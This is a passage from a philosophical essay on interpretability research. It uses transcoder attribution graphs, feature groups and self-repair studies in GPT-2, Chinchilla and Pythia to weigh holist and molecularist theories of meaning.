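Because attention patterns are frozen, the graphs generally don't show why the model attends to a particular token. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the reason the model attended to it, which is that it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns at their original values during their interventions, so heads could not compensate by attending elsewhere. These experiments are therefore a weaker test of whether a boundary holds than the knockouts in GPT-2 small.

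The transcoder also misses part of what Haiku's MLPs do, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Without the error corrections, the best replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give individual graphs two scores. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

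Even an accurate transcoder might reach the right output through a different computation from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

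The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by dividing general features into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In feature absorption, a general feature develops exceptions, as when a feature for US cities excludes New York and Los Angeles.

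Later work has addressed some of these problems. Grindrod describes Matryoshka autoencoders, a 2025 design by Bart Bussmann and colleagues that trains some groups of features to do more of the reconstruction on their own. This encourages general features to survive alongside specific ones and reduces absorption. Anthropic has released its method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, so others can apply it to other models. According to its PyPI page, the library needs a model that already has transcoders, and its graphs still contain error nodes.

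### Separate groups for concepts and relations

Grouping features by hand is another weakness. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated part of the grouping in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt (a correlation above 0.9). They dropped features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate groups, and usually only two or three groups per prompt had much effect on the answer.

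Deng and colleagues asked a model about China's capital and found one group of features for China and another for capitals. When they ablated the China group, the model named other capitals. "Madrid" was the most likely answer, at 39 per cent, and "Beijing" was no longer in the top five. When they ablated the China group and amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja". They could also replace "capital" with "language", or replace both groups at once. They ran these tests on 10 countries, 11 English words to translate and 8 verbs to transform, using prompts worded differently from those used to find the groups.

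| What the researchers replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature lowered these rates to 83, 83 and 75 per cent, so the information seems to be spread over the whole group. The country-fact groups were also fairly specific. With one ablated, the model still answered all the country questions that did not involve that group, and 93 per cent of the translation questions. The verb groups were less specific, since ablating them reduced accuracy on every task to between 63 and 73 per cent. Deng and colleagues also chose or combined the groups by hand after the method found them, and their tasks were small.

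The China group comes closer than any circuit of heads to meeting the requirements for an inference cluster. The group was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the rest of the model did not restore "Beijing" after the group was removed. The lack of recovery may be partly because the group spans nearly all the layers, so removing it also removes features that might otherwise have taken over.

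But it seems to be a group for a subject, not for a set of inferences. It helps to produce collateral information about China, such as its capital, currency and language, and the relation groups that complete these inferences are also used for other countries. Replacements involving the relations closest to word meaning were among the least successful. When Deng and colleagues replaced only the relation in a verb prompt, they redirected it to synonyms or antonyms in 0 per cent of cases. When they also replaced the verb, they succeeded in 2 per cent of cases for synonyms and 0 per cent for antonyms. They point out that such questions have many acceptable answers, and suggest that attention heads may handle these relations.

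Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features can be functional analogues of concepts. On the criteria they discuss, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should respond to many descriptions of the bridge, respond most strongly only to the bridge, and play a causal role that helps explain the model's success in talking about it. The China group arguably meets similar conditions. Some of these criteria come from functional role semantics, on which a state's content depends on what it does in the system. If that is right, the dispute between holists and molecularists arises again over whether all of a feature's effects fix its content or only some of them.

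### The distributional case for holism

The holist's case rests on how language models learn words. According to the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) illustrate this hypothesis in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* with a toy table of how often three words occur near three others.

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
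|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Modern models learn their vectors by predicting words and adjust them to the context, but Grindrod and colleagues argue that a word's representation still depends on its relations to other words, so these models embody a form of holism. The researchers acknowledge the objection that meaning may determine how people use words, in which case the vectors merely reflect that meaning.

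They also answer the objection that, on a holist view, any change in one word's meaning changes the meanings of all the others. Every point in a space can move while the distances between points stay the same, so only changes in relative distance matter. They built small models from growing collections of text and argue that words used often and consistently are less prone to such changes.

The discovery of features suggests that word meanings are combinations of features, which Grindrod (2026) calls the feature composition view. One argument for this view is that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so the features must be parts of the activation. Grindrod replies that if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could reuse many of the columns to rebuild other words, but the columns would not be parts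 of the words' meanings.

He also argues that actual features make poor building blocks. Many stand for grammatical forms, programming terms or very specific topics. On the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature in a small model stands for forms of "grow", which leaves little for the other features to add. A larger autoencoder may replace separate features for colours and shapes with features for "red circle" and "blue square", which are further from basic meanings. An autoencoder with tens of millions of features has more features than the model has words. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units of the same kind as words, and no more basic.

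### Does countability save the holist picture?

If features are units like words, Grindrod can add them to the holist's network of words, where connections are stronger between nodes that are closer in meaning. But features are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another between any two, and he finds it hard to see how infinitely many features could form a network of nodes. He replies that most of these intermediate directions mean nothing. We shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. The space of meanings is therefore at least partly discrete, and as long as that is true, the holist picture remains possible.

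For the reply to work, the holist needs the features to be discrete, not just countable. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, yet between any two of them there is another. On Grindrod's account, two spaces represent a word in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, but if there is always another feature in between, nothing has a nearest neighbour. Discrete features can still be infinite in number, since the whole numbers form an infinite network if we connect each to the next. Grindrod's examples are meant to show that the features are discrete.

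Grindrod's examples are persuasive for people and household objects, but less so for quantities. Haiku has features for sums near a certain value, and a feature for sums near 91.5 would make sense between features for sums near 91 and near 92. Grindrod allows for such exceptions, mentioning words like "tall", so they limit his claim without refuting it.

Feature splitting is more troublesome. Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has. Suppose the nearest neighbours of "Texas" in a small set of features are "Oklahoma" and "Louisiana". A larger set might contain separate features for Texan law, Texan food and Texan football, all closer to "Texas" than any other state is. On this account, the word's meaning would change because its nearest neighbours had changed, even though the language model stayed the same. To avoid this, the holist needs a reason to treat one set of features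 as the right one. Grindrod mentions an argument by Patrick Leask and colleagues that no such set exists, but doesn't rely on it because it is preliminary. The holist could also avoid the problem by restricting the network to words, but then it would no longer accommodate features.

### A place for the molecularist

The molecularist agrees with the composition view that only a few things fix a word's meaning, and with the holist that these things are relations rather than parts. This avoids a problem Jerry Fodor raised for composition. If colour is part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave a remainder that distinguishes red from other colours, but it is hard to say what that remainder could mean by itself. The molecularist needs no remainder, because they only claim that someone who understands "red" must be ready to infer "coloured".

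Closeness in meaning is the wrong relation for this purpose, though, because it has no direction. "Kill" is as close to "die" as "die" is to "kill", but the inference goes only from "kill" to "die". Closeness can also conceal a difference in inferential role. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions that activate Haiku's antonym features all have positive inner products with those that activate its synonym features, although the two kinds of feature lead to opposite answers. The edges of an attribution graph suit a molecularist better, because they have a direction and represent causal influence.

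A molecularist would still have to say which edges in the graph fix meaning. Grindrod considers Noam Chomsky's suggestion that empirical research might one day separate truths of meaning from other truths. That could help her, but the features found so far do not provide this separation. The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" reflects a fact of geography, yet it appears in the graph in the same form as a link between meanings would.

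The transcoder's weights don't supply a boundary either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so all of them are connected, and two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. To find the connections that matter, they rescale each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

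$$V_{ij}^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This removes many nonsensical connections and leaves a shorter list of strong ones. But it favours features that often occur together, and people probably mention Dallas and Texas together more often than they say that bachelors are unmarried.

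## Self-repair measured in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku held attention patterns fixed, so they could not show how attention heads respond when part of a model is missing. Two earlier studies measured that response in more varied text than the sentences in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers while a model recalled facts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while several models predicted ordinary text. The models are several years old and later work has offered other explanations of the results, but these studies are still the main source for how researchers define and measure self-repair.

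### Removing an attention layer during factual recall

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the one about Honus Wagner's sport, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

One measure was the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer. The other was its total effect, measured by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. Single replacements gave noisy results, so the results were averaged over 15 replacements.

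For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is the sign of self-repair. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues kept the layer ablated and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than it had in the intact model, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They admit the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the ablation still does some damage on average.

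In the intact model, several late MLPs lower the score of the current top candidate token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Removing the attention layer also made these MLPs lower the score less, so part of the recovery came from weaker erasure rather than from another component replacing the layer.

To add up the two responses, McGrath and colleagues defined the compensatory effect of ablating layer $m$ as the total change in the direct effects of everything after it:

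$$CE_m = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} \left( DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}} \right)$$

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. This figure measures how regular the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. On average, the compensation was smaller than the loss at every layer past the 13th.

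Attention layers did more of the compensating after early-layer ablations, but at layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from the erasing MLPs. The image of a head growing back therefore fits layer 23 poorly.

### A model trained without dropout

In their abstract, McGrath and colleagues call it surprising that these effects occur in a model trained without any form of dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout was the reason for backup heads, and McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" this hypothesis. Their result shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a different model.

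They also find self-repair puzzling more generally, because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use and so the ability looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture, but did not test, that training may occasionally break a component by accident, and that it would then help if other components could compensate.

### Defining self-repair for a single head

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual recall is only one task. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time on general text. They define self-repair as

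$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 2 points directly, and that its replacement output contributes nothing. Then $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is −2. If the score falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 points. If the score falls by 3, the result is −1, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage in later components and not as a negative kind of repair.

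The definition measures how much of the loss disappeared, but not how it disappeared. In each of the following invented cases, an ablation lowers the score from 10 to 9.5.

| Case | Ablated head | Component that responds | Everything else | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head contributes little | 0.5 → 0 | None | 9.5 | 0 |
| A later head takes over | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Neurons stop opposing the answer | 2 → 0 | −1.5 → 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

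We can't tell these cases apart from the fall in the score alone. Measuring the head's direct effect separates the case with no repair from the other two, but we have to examine the later components to tell whether they took over from the head or stopped opposing it. McGrath and colleagues make the same distinction with a toy model, in which the output is unchanged after an ablation either because something replaces the missing signal or because something had been cancelling it.

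If a later head takes over, the small fall in the score understates what the ablated head was doing, because that head supplied 2 of the 10 points. If neurons were opposing the head, the ablation correctly measures its net contribution of 0.5, because the head raised the score by 2 but also triggered the opposition that lowered it by 1.5.

### Incomplete and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda's main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and a million tokens from The Pile, its training data. They replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. Since a head usually makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, they also averaged self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens (about 20,000) where the head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, and they found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2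 and Llama.

The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still tended to lower the score a little. It also varied so much that Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as a fixed percentage of repair for all late heads. For one head in Pythia-410M, later components might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Another head in that model had large direct effects, but they did not predict how far the score would fall.

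These results are less orderly than those from Chinchilla 7B, where a straight line fitted the response well at some layers. The studies used different models and text, and ablated parts of different sizes, so they don't show which of these factors explains the difference in results.

### Repair by rescaling

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, even though there are no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all the repairing. For these last-layer heads, only the final normalisation could respond. It divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length before the model computes the logits.

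A head that strongly supports the right answer often writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 2 points, and $S/S'$ is 1.05. The first term is 0.5 and the second is −2.1, so the logit falls by 1.6 instead of 2. The 0.4 points of self-repair are 5 per cent of the 8 points that the other components contributed.

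For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another last-layer head sometimes raised the score of the correct token, although that head had been adding to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of rescaling at around 30 per cent, but they describe this figure in two ways. In their analysis, it is a share of the head's direct effect, averaged after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. In their discussion, they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which would generally be a different number unless the repair was complete. They call the figure only a rough indication, because a few extreme tokens dominate the average without those limits.

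Rescaling seems to matter less in some later experiments. Ahmad and colleagues used a task of judging statements true or false, and attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) held the rescaling fixed in the indirect-object circuit. The backup heads still kept about 80 per cent of the importance they had gained when the name movers were removed.

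### Neurons that stop opposing the answer

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLPs' erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron in that layer that did most to restore the correct token's score. On most of the tokens they examined, this neuron lowered that score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, an effect they call anti-erasure.

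A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The helpful neurons varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens where the last MLP layer did most to repair the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the last layer changed their contributions slightly, and that many of these changes cancelled out.

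Takeover and anti-erasure can happen together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M, the contribution of backup heads rose while the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero.

### What a small effect leaves open

If ablating a component changes little, the component may have done nothing, or something else may have made up for its loss. So ablation alone can't determine which components belong to a circuit. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so self-repair may also hide the components that matter most.

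Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this than one might expect. Researchers looking for a circuit only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A component whose measured effect is 70 per cent too small may still stand out. The risk of missing an important component is greatest when it is borderline, and on narrow tasks where self-repair is complete. Self-repair is fairly close to complete on the indirect-object task, where removing all three name movers lowered the model's score by 5 per cent in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by about 11 per cent when Gong and colleagues repeated it.

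Backups are harder to find than the components they replace. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for candidates whose effect is larger when the main heads are gone. On the indirect-object task, this method ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method using only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at finding the backup heads.

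A researcher therefore has to specify which components are missing before asking which others matter. Gong and colleagues' method starts from a known set of main heads, and a different set would have different backups. For a molecularist, this means a circuit found in the intact model may leave out components that would sustain an inference if others were missing. As with the speaker who has a backup state for "a", this doesn't show that the model lacks a mechanism for the inference.

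### Which component is responsible?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should attribute the output to the original attention layer or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular event, may help answer this.

Philosophers have discussed similar cases as pre-emption, the problem raised by Suzy's and Billy's rocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives another example that is closer to self-repair. Two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing this, does not shoot. The first assassin clearly caused the death, even though the second would have killed him if she hadn't. If a cause is defined as something without which the effect would not have happened, she is wrongly ruled out as a cause. A researcher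 makes the same mistake by concluding that a component is idle because ablating it changes nothing.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that heads may work like the second assassin. On their hypothesis, several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that stops later heads from repeating it. They found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, which fits this idea. When they gave the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit the input that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. However, heads with some basic functions, such as induction heads, do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

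David Lewis handled the case of the two assassins by looking at a later stage of the process. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Measuring a head's direct effect at the end of the residual stream works in much the same way, because by then it is too late for a backup to respond.

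Lewis's solution does not work for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits the bottle. More recent theories hold fixed what the backup actually did, which in this case means that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, it would not have broken, so Suzy's throw was a cause. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect in the same way, by changing one component and holding all the others at the values they had in the intact model.

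When a backup takes over, both methods lead to the same answer to McGrath and colleagues' question. The original layer caused the intact model's output, and the backup would have done so only if the original had been ablated. But the direct effect can't replace ablation for deciding which components belong to a circuit. Early layers in Chinchilla 7B had almost no direct effect, although ablating them did a lot of damage, because they work through later layers. Holding everything fixed is also less informative about erasure. It gives the head in the third row of the table a score of 2 points, which leaves out the opposing effect that the head itself triggered.

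A molecularist might instead want the boundary to include whatever keeps an inference going after damage. Taken literally, that would include rescaling, which depends on the length of the whole residual stream and therefore on every component that writes to it. The cluster for "kill" would then contain the entire model. This would be a poor argument for holism, because rescaling multiplies every token's score by the same factor and carries no information about killing or dying. Similarly, the nutrient supply in Davies's example affected the speaker's memory cells without being sensitive to what they stored.

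The molecularist can reasonably require that a compensating part carry information relevant to the inference. A backup head that finds and copies the right name meets this requirement. Erasing MLPs are a harder case because they respond to the model's own leading candidate, and McGrath and colleagues doubt that they have a clear meaning in terms of the text.

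## Why compensation occurs: copy suppression and standing counterweights

When later components make up for an ablated one, they may be spares that were idle until the ablation, like the A′ that the second speaker of the toy language kept in reserve for "a". Or they may have been active all along, and the ablation only changed what they respond to. If models have real spares, one inference can have two mechanisms, one of them idle. Otherwise it has a single mechanism, and a researcher who looks only for components that favour the right answer will miss some of its parts.

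### A head that lowers the score of predicted words

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the score of the right name. McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text and found that its main role there is what they call copy suppression. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

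1. Components in earlier layers raise the score of "love", which has already occurred in the text.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because the model is on course to predict it.
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which helps "war" to win.

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps in the head's weights. For 96 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token that draws most of the head's attention is the one the model is predicting. For 85 per cent, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. They don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

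If a researcher ablates the earlier components, the model no longer predicts "love", so head 10.7 has nothing to suppress. The score for "love" loses the head's suppression along with the earlier components' support, so it falls by less than the support it lost. This looks like repair for the same reason that anti-erasure in MLP neurons does.

In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by lowering that name's score. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total rise.

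When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, but the backup name movers attend to it less. If the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and so raise its score. McDougall and colleagues found signs in the weights that the name movers influence the backup heads in this way. They also removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary". This made little difference to most of the backup heads, so something else in that output must reduce their attention to the name.

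Copy suppression probably has a use unrelated to damage. Removing head 10.7's direct effect shifts GPT-2 small from overconfidence to underconfidence, so McDougall and colleagues speculate that the head may keep predictions from becoming too extreme. They also speculate that it may correct a tendency to repeat earlier words too readily. They found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which, like Chinchilla 7B, were trained without dropout.

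### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues generalise this idea in an October 2026 preprint from Lexsi Labs, a company laboratory. They argue that compensating components have a fixed connection to the ablated component, and that this connection is active before the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) to judge statements true or false. The true statements came from the collection of facts that Meng and colleagues released with ROME. For each one, they made a false version that differed only in the attribute, for instance by naming the wrong city. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model.

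In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that does much of the work. Giving the core the values it has on the partner statement removed between 53 and 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's activation $a$ on a continuous scale. If $m$ is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement in question, then

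$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of +1 the core has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the partner statement.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so doses of +1, 0 and −1 on the true statement set the neuron to 6, 4 and 2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement instead of just removing its signal. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the normal signal.

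Other ablations also give doses that the researcher did not choose. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference texts are balanced, but the dose for one pair in this study had a size of 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the other text has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer.

### Own contribution and coupling

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict at each dose. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core receives the same dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They found that this contribution, $E$, roughly follows a straight line:

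$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term, own, is what the component contributes at dose 0, when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$, the coupling, measures how strongly the core's signal reaches the verdict through this component and in which direction. If $\gamma$ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component works against the core, and they call it a counterweight.

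The table gives an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and $\gamma$ = −1.5, and a relay with the opposite slope.

| Dose | State of the core | Counterweight's contribution | Relay's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |

The counterweight hinders the right verdict in the first row and helps it in the second because the signal it receives has changed. The values of own and $\gamma$ are the same in every row, so the counterweight has not switched on to replace the core.

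A single ablation can't distinguish a standing counterweight from a spare part that switches on when the core fails, because it tests only one reduced level of the core's signal. If the signal is weakened gradually, a spare part's output should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough and then begin to rise, whereas a counterweight should respond to any change in the signal.

### Results in the four models

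Ahmad and colleagues chose components to test by searching the weights for those that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". Most were single neurons. Of the 81 that came after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers warn that the ratio of counterweights to relays reflects how they chose the components.

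They describe these 68 as following the law, but the test showed only that the slope was not zero, not that the response was linear. The evidence for linearity comes from the contributions at doses of +½ and −½, which they predicted using lines fitted only to doses of +1, 0 and −1. The predictions explained between 65 per cent (in Mistral) and 91 per cent (in Llama) of the variance. In Mistral, they reached 65 per cent only by using separate own terms for true and false statements. With one own term for both, the line predicted the contributions less well than each component's average did.

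Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly curved line fitted the new points better still. The response also flattened once they pushed the core beyond full reversal. Neither result weakens the main idea much, because the response only has to be gradual to count against spare parts, and it was. The evidence has a gap, however, because each point is an average over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still change smoothly.

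Many counterweights also never became helpers within the natural range of the core's activations. Of the 53 sign-changing components for which the researchers could compare predicted and observed crossing points, 32 crossed only at doses beyond full reversal. Within the natural range, many counterweights only opposed the right verdict less, which is the same kind of effect as the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda found in single neurons.

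The best evidence that the couplings are part of the model, rather than an artifact of the experiment, comes from the weights. For each component, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions the component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the match can't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

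### Seven heads in the indirect-object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the circuit that made backup heads well known. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and built pairs of sentences by swapping the two names. Of the heads that other researchers had already linked to the task, ten lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

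Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which fits its role in copy suppression. The next steepest was −0.13. The seven also include head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues counted as a main name mover. A head can therefore be both a main name mover, which helps to produce the answer, and a backup, which contributes more when the other name movers contribute less.

The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It seems to receive the core's signal largely through 10.7, and when the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became straight too. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 11.10 often makes up for the loss of 10.7. When one head suppresses a word, the model predicts that word less strongly, which leaves less for the next head to suppress.

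The result is weaker for the backup heads. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues named, two are in the core's own layer, so the core can't affect them. Four followed the law, and the other two had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The four slopes add up to only −0.25, much smaller in magnitude than the slope of head 10.7 alone. Yet in McDougall and colleagues' ablation, heads other than the two negative ones supplied 61 per cent of the repair. The two experiments measured different things, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the backup heads seem to have responded much less to the dose than to ablation.

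One possible reason is that changing the dose never removes the name movers. At dose 0, their output is halfway between copying "Mary" and copying "John". If copying a name makes the backup heads attend to it less, this output may reduce their attention to both names. Ablation removes both influences, which could let the backup heads respond.

The number of heads that pass also depends on the analysis. When Ahmad and colleagues took their comparison values as they had for the true/false task, all ten heads passed. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed, but one earlier head passed even though the core cannot affect it.

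### The disagreement over normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues found that the final rescaling of the residual stream explained much less of the compensation than Rushing and Nanda had estimated. Ahmad and colleagues' main argument is that rescaling multiplies every contribution by the same positive number, so it can change a contribution's size but not its sign. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma went from −1.42 to +1.22 as the dose changed. The rescaling factor stayed between about 0.89 and 1.16 and often moved in the wrong direction to explain the change.

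The two results are compatible. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one value with another, which can lengthen it. They acknowledge that rescaling is a real effect when researchers delete components, and that their check does not cover such cases. They also checked only one component in each of three models.

This makes it harder to accept Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda thought that unlikely because the amount of repair varied so much from token to token. Ahmad and colleagues reply that resampling gives each token a different dose. If the original dose was +1 and the slope is −1.5, a resampled dose of +1 leaves the counterweight's contribution unchanged, while a dose of −1 changes it by 3 points. The amount of repair would therefore vary between tokens even if the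 component behaved perfectly regularly. But they did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiments to see how much of the variation this explains. And if rescaling contributes whenever researchers delete a component, deletion produces self-repair in at least two ways.

Nobody appears to have replicated the dose experiments or published a criticism of them yet, and Ahmad and colleagues have promised to release their code only with a later version. They cite concurrent work by Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found interactions in the indirect-object circuit that also grow linearly with the size of the intervention. The rest of the evidence comes from one task with a single-word answer, so the findings may not hold for longer answers or other kinds of inference.

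### Are backups dormant or standing?

The strongest case for dormant backups comes from Gong and colleagues, who also studied the indirect-object circuit. When they removed the name movers and the backup heads together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. We would expect this if the backup heads are spares for the name movers, because losing either group would do little harm as long as the other remained.

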